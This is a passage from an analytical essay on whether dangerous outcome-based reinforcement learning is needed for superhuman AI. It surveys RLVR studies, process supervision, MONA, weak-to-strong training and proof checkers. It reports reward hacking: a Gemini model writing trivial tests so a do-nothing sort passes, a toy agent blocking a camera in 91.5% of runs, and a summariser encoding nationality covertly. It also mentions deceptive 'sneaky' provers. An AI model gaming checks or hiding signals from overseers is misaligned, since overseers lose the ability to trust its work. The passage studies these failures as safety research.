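In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use Goodhart's law to explain the general problem. This is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They tell a story, which they admit is probably invented, about a factory that had to meet a quota for the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When managers switched to a quota by weight, it produced a few enormous ones. The same thing happens when a planner or an RL algorithm does the optimising, and stronger optimisation makes it worse. For example, a planner told to find the cheapest payroll design might choose one that saves money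 by not paying people.

Searching while the system is in use brings back much of the danger, but it has some advantages over RL. It leaves the model unchanged, so a bizarre plan for one company doesn't make the model more likely to produce bizarre plans for the next. The developer can also read the plan before anyone acts on it, reject plans that nobody understands, or search through 100 proposals instead of a million. With RL, the unwanted strategy becomes part of the model, and the developer may not know it is there.

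These safeguards work only if people use them. A company that rejects every plan it can't understand also gives up the inhuman strategies, but if it keeps those plans, it is relying on a forecast that nobody can check. Search may well be a route to qualitatively superhuman ability without outcome-based RL. If so, the necessity claim is false as worded, but the concern about inhuman strategies largely remains.

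### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues doubt that imitation is safe even without search. People deceive each other and want to survive, and a model that imitates them can pick up both tendencies. They also doubt that imitation would keep AI at human level. A model trained on nearly everything people have written has broader knowledge than any person. It can use tools and fast search algorithms, and millions of copies can share information far faster than people can talk. They suggest that self-replication alone might let such a system surpass human capabilities.

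That is a good reason not to treat imitation as harmless, but most of these advantages are quantitative. Millions of copies that communicate quickly are an example of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. Search is an exception, for the reasons above, and breadth may be another if it lets a model combine very large numbers of facts.

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A text predictor trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that somebody wrote it. A Scientist AI would try to explain why someone wrote it, and separately estimate whether it is true.

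They argue that such a system could even design experiments without RL. Suppose it gives equal probability to two explanations for incorrect wages: the payroll program mishandles midnight, or it mishandles the change to summer time. Testing the program on a night shift in July would distinguish them, because only the midnight explanation predicts an error there, whereas both predict one for a night shift when the clocks change. The system can calculate from its predictions alone that the July test would provide one bit of information.

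To stop the system's forecasts from influencing events, people could ask it what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and the extra power brings it closer to that solution. By contrast, they cite evidence that more training can make current models more deceptive.

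If this works, it could yield qualitatively superhuman science. A theory that explains cancer better than any human theory might be very strange, but Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be mostly interpretable, like those of human science, in which case people could learn them. One reason for doubt is that AlphaFold has not yet given biologists new intuitions about folding.

Bengio and colleagues published Scientist AI as a research plan and did not claim to have built one. It also can't remove the danger of search by itself. Someone who asks it how likely each of a million business plans is to succeed, then carries out the one with the highest probability, has turned it into a planner. Bengio and colleagues would also have the system estimate the harm from each action and block actions that are too risky. This seems sensible, but it makes safety depend on how well the system predicts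 harm from plans unlike anything in its data.

### Copying a model that learned by RL

The easiest way to build a superhuman imitator would be to imitate something that is already superhuman. A network trained to copy AlphaGo Zero's moves would learn its inhuman strategies without playing a game. But this would not show that such strategies can be discovered without RL, because AlphaGo Zero needed RL to find them.

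The danger also carries over, because the imitator can learn any hidden ways of cheating. Before training the imitator, the developer could remove demonstrations that engineers don't understand. This would make the imitator safer, but it would also remove the inhuman strategies that were the reason for copying that model.

Training a model to imitate a stronger one can make it worse. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes training a Qwen language model on a mix of its own and a stronger model's successful attempts at seven kinds of task. Qwen's average success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1%. It fell on all seven kinds of task, with the largest drop, 29.9 percentage points, in payroll auditing. The researchers attributed the decline to how the demonstrations interacted with the harness, the software through which the models worked, rather than to the quality of the demonstrations.

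Training a model to imitate its own successes is a simple form of RL. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the failures contribute nothing to Turner's formula, which reduces to ordinary imitation of the successes. A developer who searches through a million plans, keeps the ones that worked and trains the model on them is also doing this kind of RL.

A method labeled "imitation learning" may therefore involve a lot of trial and error. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) compared several such methods on six Atari games. VAIL, an established method, averaged 0.37 times the demonstrator's score, while the paper's own method averaged 5.33 times. The paper's method adds exploration, which means trying things the demonstrator didn't do, so its result is weak evidence of how far copying alone can go.

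Purely human data is also getting harder to find. People now publish a lot of text and code written by RL-trained models, and a new base model trained on the internet will learn partly from their output. Go players have copied ideas from programs since 2017, so even a model trained only on human games from the past few years would pick up strategies that RL discovered. A clean test of how capable prediction alone can make a model would need Go games from before 2017 and text from before chatbots.

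## Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

RL might improve a language model's mathematical ability just by making it more reliable with methods that its base model already used occasionally, which is called elicitation. Or RL might build an ability that the base model lacked.

If RL only elicits abilities a model already has, any inhuman strategy in an RL-trained model must have come from somewhere else, most likely text prediction. A developer could then find the same strategy by sampling the base model many times and checking the answers, which would count against the claim that general superhuman capabilities require the most dangerous kinds of RL. If RL builds new abilities, that claim gains some support, though other methods might build them too.

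Most research on this question uses RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which results are checked automatically. Researchers compare a model before and after this training, and their findings depend heavily on how many attempts they allow it.

### One attempt or 256

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

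pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average results across a set of problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. After RL, it has a 60% chance of solving each problem in 80% of the set, and it never solves the rest.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained model at 80 attempts per problem. Almost anyone would rather use the RL-trained model, but training has left it unable to solve a fifth of the problems. That loss doesn't show up in a test with one attempt per problem, while 256 attempts are too many to show how much more reliable the model has become on the rest.

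### The case that RL only elicits

Real models behaved rather like this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. They used six sets of mathematics problems, as well as programming tasks and problems with diagrams. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems. The base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics set called Minerva, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

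They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through a longer training run and tested it on problems that it had not trained on.

| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American school competition. The RL-trained model could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. In a sample of programming tasks, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model had missed and failed four that the base model had solved. On two AIME problems where this was measured, the RL-trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to give.

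By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason through large-scale RL.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. In their view, RL struggles to find it because attempts that differ greatly from what the base model would suggest are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. They thought RL might still produce new reasoning with better exploration, more training, or tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results.

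Their own data also had exceptions to this pattern. When they compared six RL algorithms on the same model, three finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems, by at most 0.6 points. On an easier set, MATH500, all six did. The losses in the table above grew as training went on, which suggests that some of them come from training for too long.

### Is a large number of attempts a fair test?

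One objection to pass@k is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of hitting a given answer within 1,024 attempts. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions that the model could guess without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six questions, and the RL-trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, and it can hardly explain the programming results, since a guessed program will almost never pass a full set of tests.

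Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, raised a more serious objection. During training, a model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the best estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 is then

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 0.999999999999999.

More training on that problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can lower pass@256 on other problems, because the model comes to use a few approaches and drops others that those problems need. Most ordinary RLVR is training of this kind, so pass@256 would tend to fall even if the model were learning some new things.

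Chen and colleagues followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times out of 256. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. They then designed a method that trains mostly on such problems. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On the other three test sets, it roughly matched the base model.

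These gains are real but small, and some of the apparent change is due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts in a test about 60% of the time. The problem can therefore look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next, even with no training in between. Chen and colleagues analyzed this sampling noise, and their experiment with restricted training is less affected by it than the counts of individual problems are.

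### Problems the base model never solves

A better test is to start with tasks on which the base model has practically no success. Ordinary RLVR tends to fail here for a simple reason. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage controls how strongly training adjusts the model towards or away from that attempt. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time.

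The developer can get round this by giving partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that a small, four-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved, however often it tried. Rewarding only complete solutions failed, as expected. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, so a payroll patch that got three of ten shifts right would earn 0.3. For about 450 training steps, the model still fully solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. It then improved quickly and ended up solving almost 100% of them.

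*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters started with about a 0.5% chance of producing a target behaviour. Training with a single reward at the end failed, but frequent rewards along the way raised the rate to nearly 50%. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing easier problems into the training also helped a model solve a harder task that it could not solve at first.

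Another option is to show the model a few solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. They failed about 38 others that the base models had solved.

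Results for ordinary RLVR vary widely around the average. It raised one Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered a Llama model's score on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Testing only one model could therefore seem to support either side of the argument, depending on the model. The base model's strength seems to matter a lot. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with three billion parameters failed at the reasoning task both before and after RL, whereas RL helped models with at least seven billion on many of the questions.

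### Longer training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) was an early reply to Yue and colleagues. It ran RL for much longer than usual and reported that the trained model could solve problems its base model could not.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to explain why ProRL and Yue and colleagues got such different results. They think a model relies on what it learned first. To test this, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied RL. The network became more confident in the common digits and lost coverage overall. A network that began RL with random weights did not lose coverage.

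They found signs of the same thing in language models. If training barely changes how a network works, a straight-line approximation should predict its new outputs:

new output ≈ old output + slope × change in the weights.

For four models trained with RL, this approximation was very accurate, with an average KL divergence from the real model of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained by imitation, it was very inaccurate, with average divergences of 12.7 and 17.9. RL apparently changed how the models used their existing features, whereas imitation changed the features themselves.

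Nguyen and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on easy and hard mathematics problems. Training on the easy problems reduced pass@128 on all three test sets. Training on the hard ones raised it on two sets and lowered it on the third, by about one point or less each time. When they continued training on the hard problems for four times as long, pass@k rose steadily on problems that the base model had never solved, but the model got worse at problems it could solve before, and overall pass@k fell.

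This would explain the conflicting results fairly well. On unfamiliar puzzles, where ProRL expanded what the model could do, a base model has few solutions to lose, so training mostly adds new ones. In school mathematics, where base models already perform well, the losses can exceed the gains. This explanation is still tentative because the evidence on hard problems comes from one small model.

### When does sharpening become a new ability?

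Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to "already contain" an ability. Any language model, even one with random weights, gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense it contains every proof. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the model would need to find a given proof.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model can solve new problems by getting better at skills it already has. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It will get them all right with probability 0.7^40, or about once in 1.6 million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem about once in eight attempts. It can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

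Researchers have also looked inside the networks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how the model represents arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in RL and clear by the end. It presents them as abilities that RL built from scratch. Both findings could be right, since the papers examined different things. The 13 features might also have been linked to reasoning all along, but too weakly to detect.

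We think the evidence now favours a middle position. Ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model could sometimes do, and often makes it lose some rarer solutions. But *RL Grokking Recipe* makes it hard to defend the stronger view that RL can't add abilities, unless anything the base model has a nonzero chance of producing counts as an ability it already had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sensibly treats preserving rare solutions, making good ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate jobs. It adds that discovery takes something more than a reward for the final result, such as a curriculum, search, tools or a teacher.

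This helps the necessity claim a little. When a model never solves a task on its own, a teacher's worked solution can get RL started, but it can pass on only strategies that the teacher has. Partial credit from tests can also get RL started, and it can reward an odd program that nobody understands. So RL could in principle move towards an inhuman strategy in small steps, as long as partly successful versions score better than useless ones. None of these experiments shows that happening. The models were small, people already knew how to solve the problems, and the researchers were looking for correct answers, not strange methods. The mathematics results of October 2026 came from a far stronger model, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with its base model to tell what RL contributed.

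### How little a reward tells the model

The philosopher Toby Ord addressed the question by considering how much information a reward contains. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay on the inefficiency of RL, he estimated that a model learns about 3 bits from each token for most of its text-prediction training. As a rough check, he divided GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ tokens of training text and also got about 3 bits per token.

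With outcome-based RL, a whole attempt yields at most 1 bit of information. The early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they learned less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two might run to a million tokens. By these figures, text prediction offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token.

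A million attempts with a 50% chance of success provide at most a million bits of information, about as much as a plain text file of 20,000 words. That seems far too little to teach a model a new field, but it could be plenty for picking out the best of what the model already knows, which fits what Yue and colleagues found.

Ord warned against reading too much into these numbers, which are upper limits on what a model could learn. Partial credit can raise the limit for RL. The bits also differ in value, because whether a patch works matters more to a developer than the exact wording of an online comment. For example, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games contained at most 29 million bits about who won, or less than 4 megabytes. Together with the rules and a search through possible moves, this was enough to make it far better at Go than any human.

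Ord concluded that RL improves models less broadly than text prediction does. RL can take a system past human level at one narrow task, but DeepMind found that training a program on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another. Text prediction teaches a model something about every subject people write about. He therefore expected RL to improve models mainly on the tasks that developers choose, with fewer unexpected abilities like those that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

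If Ord is right, a developer who wants a general-purpose system might need to apply RL separately in many fields. Outcome-based RL could then be necessary for wildly superhuman general ability but too expensive to produce it. The more RL in one field improves performance in others, the less this would hold. In the small experiments on causal reasoning, RL carried over to other types of question better than imitation did, once the model was large enough. But those were all questions about probability, which differ from each other much less than mathematics differs from diplomacy.

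### What RL is worth in computing power

Another measure of RL's contribution is how much more computing power a developer would have to put into text prediction to get the same improvement. In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant guessed that RL on code was worth a factor of 2 to 3 for the best models of the time, such as Claude 3, but said they were extremely unsure. That figure is out of date because it predates the reasoning models, which developers trained with far more RL.

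In October 2025 Ord published rough numbers for the newer models, based on charts that OpenAI had released for o1 and o3. Ten times as much RL improved scores in AIME-style mathematics about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long. Earlier estimates by other researchers equated 1,000 times as much reasoning with 100 times as much text-prediction training. Together, these estimates imply that multiplying RL by r has about the same effect as multiplying text-prediction training by r^(1/3). A tenfold increase in RL is then equivalent to about 2.2 times as much text-prediction training, and the 10,000-fold increase that Ord read from the charts for o1 and o3 is equivalent to about 22 times as much.

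The evidence for the rule comes from a handful of charts, some without numbers on one axis, and from a kind of problem that suits RL unusually well. Applying the rule to writing or business advice would therefore be unwise.

Ord also split the gains of the first reasoning models into two parts. RL improved the answers somewhat when the model wrote the same number of tokens, but most of the improvement came from letting it reason for about 30 times as long. He expected this pattern to continue, because increasing RL had been cheap only while RL was a small part of the total training cost. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on text prediction, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

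A year later, the split is still plausible but hard to test. Ord predicted that more of AI's progress would come from longer reasoning, not that progress would stop, so the clear progress in mathematics since then doesn't contradict him. The published results don't show how much of that progress came from longer reasoning, and companies rarely release the training curves needed to find out.

The gain from RL is also hard to separate from the gain from longer reasoning. A base model usually can't make good use of 30 times as many tokens, and RL teaches it to check its work, notice a mistake and try something else. If the longer reasoning is useful only because of the RL, crediting the gain to the reasoning understates what a developer would lose by giving up RL. On Ord's numbers, each GPT generation used about 100 times as much computing power as the last, so a factor of 22 is about two-thirds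 of a generation on a logarithmic scale. A developer who wanted the same mathematical ability without that RL would need a much more capable base model, which is the trade Greenblatt warned against.

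## Can superhuman ability be trained with safer rewards?

A developer who gives up the most dangerous RL can still reward a model for steps that an overseer approves, answers that a weaker judge can check, or proofs that a computer verifies. If any of these methods could produce general, qualitatively superhuman ability without teaching inhuman strategies, the most dangerous RL would not be necessary. Even if none can, they could reduce how much useful work a developer loses by avoiding riskier training of the same underlying model.

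### Rewarding good steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based reward for language models, using grade-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how often its final answers were wrong. They also measured how often a right answer rested on faulty reasoning, which an automatic check of the answers would miss. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a scoring model picked one.

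| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| RL on final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on a scorer's ratings | Scorer trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
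| Imitation, then RL on a scorer's ratings | Scorer trained on human ratings of steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

RL on final answers got about as many answers right as imitation did, but more of its right answers were reached through faulty reasoning. A scorer trained only on final answers worked as well as one trained on people's ratings of each step, and its scores agreed more closely with those ratings than with the final answers it was trained on. In easy mathematics, recognising sound reasoning may be the best way to predict a right answer, and Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to these problems. The figures for faulty reasoning are also rough, because the 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters agreed on it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

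Step ratings had a clearer advantage on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human ratings of steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They trained a scorer to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the same method was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

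OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also claimed a safety benefit, because the method trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiment did not test this claim, because Lightman and colleagues used ratings of individual steps to train the scorer and deliberately did no RL on the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that step ratings produce a better scorer, but did not test whether training a model with that scorer improves its reasoning.

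The raters were told to give a step a negative rating if it was incorrect or unreasonable. If they followed that rule, this kind of reward would penalize a brilliant step that looked unreasonable to them.

Having people rate each step is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do it automatically, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). A common method is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If eight of ten attempts succeed from one step and only one of ten from the next, the later step probably contains a mistake.

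This makes the reward depend on outcomes again. A step would get a high rating if it tended to lead to right answers, even if no person saw merit in it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) makes the related point that a model can learn to score steps without training on ratings of steps. So a developer can give a reward at every step and still be using outcome-based reward. Developers are more tempted to do this outside mathematics because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, it is often unclear whether an agent's action was correct, so researchers estimate its value from what eventually happens.

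The same paper notes that a model can game a learned judge whether the judge scores steps or results. It proposes checking each step with fixed rules instead. In the payroll program, a rule could require every shift to last between 0 and 24 hours, so the faulty answer of minus 16 hours would fail immediately. Such rules are hard to game, but they can't be used to judge whether a step is a good idea.

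### Looking one step ahead

Even if an overseer rates each step honestly, there is a loophole if RL adds up the ratings over a whole task. Suppose a model writes test shifts for the payroll program and then writes a patch. The overseer rates the tests, and the patch earns reward for passing them.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
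| Correct, but with no night shifts | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary RL favours the easy tests because they lead to more reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to stop this. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At step i, ordinary RL trains the model to maximise

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. MONA trains it to maximise only

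rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The model therefore compares 1.0 with 0.9 and learns to write thorough tests. It can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After about 500 steps of ordinary RL, the model would write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on tests it had not written.

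They also built a toy world called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent moves two boxes around a 4×4 grid and is supposed to push one into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole for 2 points.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often this happened from the data that the MONA team had released.

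| Behaviour after training | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated by blocking the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Excluding the penalty for moves, MONA's agent earned about 1.0 points per episode and the ordinary RL agent about 1.9, so MONA reduced the measured reward by nearly half. But the lost reward was for putting the second box in the hole, which the designers did not want, so avoiding the dangerous training sacrificed nothing they wanted in this environment. If the second box subtracts a point instead of adding one, MONA scores 1.0 and ordinary RL less than 0.1.

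The overseer in this test was unrealistically good, though, because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they made the approval noisier, the agent often had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run was hundreds of times shorter than the original training, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about learned overseers.

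MONA can take a model beyond its overseer. Let V(s) be the total reward that an expert could expect to earn from situation s onward. If the overseer bases approval on V, the model chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + V(next situation).

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the resulting model does at least as well as the expert in every situation. The expert's own action is always among the options, so the best option at each step is at least as good. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the model would be as good as possible. The researchers think agents trained this way could be strongly superhuman.

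But MONA doesn't train the model to use strategies whose early steps look bad to the overseer. A champion who hadn't seen the point of AlphaZero's bishop detour would have preferred the sensible square, so MONA would have taught that move instead. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with their method.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a patch that detects the tests and returns hard-coded answers. The developer has to make each step small enough to judge. Running a payroll department for a month is too large a step, though correcting one function might be small enough.

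The overseer must also judge a step without seeing what it leads to. To show why, Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications without giving the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject each application from the summary alone. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

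With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than that, but it had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to decide accordingly. With MONA, it scored roughly 0.4, and its decisions did not depend on nationality. The hidden signals came back when the researchers then based approval on an actual result, by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarding the summary if the copy decided correctly.

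A company would find this restriction hard to keep. Managers would want to reward whatever raised profits last month, and an overseer who learns from the model's results lets some outcomes influence the reward again. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought were still weak enough for people to notice and correct most cheating.

### Weaker judges and weaker teachers

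Another approach rewards a model for making its answers easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earns reward in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that convince it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

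The experiments again used grade-school mathematics. As training went on, people with little time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The helpful solutions became clearer to people even though only a small model had been checking them. But the model trained to be legible was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers.

This method still relies on outcomes, because the developer has to know which solutions are correct in order to train the verifier and assign the roles. It adds a penalty for correct solutions that the verifier can't follow, which should favour teachable strategies over merely checkable ones. Business plans have no answer key, so the developer would need some other way to tell helpful proposals from sneaky ones.

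In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues, also at OpenAI, investigated what a strong model learns from a teacher that knows less than it does. They had a weak model label training examples, mistakes included, and trained a stronger model on the labels. To measure the benefit, they calculated

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap.

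When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it came close to the performance of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. This required an extra term in training that strengthened GPT-4's confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and developers use such predictions as rewards for RL.

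Moses Charikar and colleagues proved a result in 2024 that helps to explain when students surpass their teachers. For certain simple prediction problems, with errors measured as average squared differences, they showed that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher,

provided that the student is able to represent the truth. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student gains exactly where it fails to copy the teacher's mistakes. A student flexible enough to reproduce every mistake has no disagreement and no guaranteed gain, which is worrying if stronger models are better at learning their overseers' blind spots.

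Weak-to-strong training mainly elicits what a model can already do. GPT-4 did better than its teacher because it had already learned most of what it needed from text prediction. A human teacher might bring out superhuman knowledge this way if the base model already contained it, but the teacher's labels could hardly supply knowledge the model lacked.

### Proofs as rewards

Proof checkers such as Lean let a model go beyond what its overseer understands. The developer gives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. This is outcome-based reward, but the model can't earn it by flattering or confusing anybody. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs with RL and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean. AlphaProof took much longer than the contestants were allowed.

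A model trained this way could learn arguments that no mathematician would think of or easily understand, without exploiting its reward. We think this is much less worrying than most RL that teaches inhuman strategies, because a baffling proof can be stored without affecting anyone, while carrying out an equally baffling business plan would have consequences.

The remaining loophole is an error in the statement to be proved. Suppose the developer wants a proof that the payroll program never calculates a negative wage, but the formal statement mistakenly covers only shifts that end both before and after they start. No such shift exists, so the statement is true of any program, including the faulty one. Developers can avoid most of these errors by writing the statements carefully, but if they let the model write them, they again face the problem of a model that sets its own tests.

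Most tasks have no such statement. A developer could translate the overtime rules into Lean, but not the requirement that employees find the new payroll system fair.

Proof-checked rewards therefore make qualitatively superhuman mathematics plausible at fairly low risk. They don't refute the claim that general superhuman capabilities require the most dangerous kinds of reinforcement learning, because the method still teaches inhuman strategies and the ability is narrow. If the ability spread to politics and business, it would be closer to the general capability Greenblatt had in mind, but a proof checker could not evaluate work in those fields.

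### What an overseer can recognise

Outside mathematics, these methods are all limited by what the overseer can recognise as good, because they rely on the overseer's approval. People can often recognise a better idea than they could have produced, so this limit can be well above the overseer's own ability.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how far above. Suppose a model proposes n payroll designs whose true quality follows a normal distribution, and an overseer picks the one that looks best. If the overseer's ratings have a correlation ρ with true quality, and their errors are also normally distributed, the chosen design is better than average by

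ρ × M(n) standard deviations,

where M(n) is the average height of the best of n random draws. M is about 2.5 for 100 designs and 4.9 for a million.

| Correlation ρ | Best-looking of 100 | Best-looking of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling ρ from 0.5 to 1 helps about as much as considering 10,000 times as many designs. But an engineer's ρ might be 0.8 for ordinary designs and close to zero for inhuman ones. It could even be negative, since AlphaGo's move 37 first looked like a mistake to experts. More training would then be useless or harmful. The calculation also assumes that the overseer's errors are random, but a model in training can learn which errors recur and exploit them.

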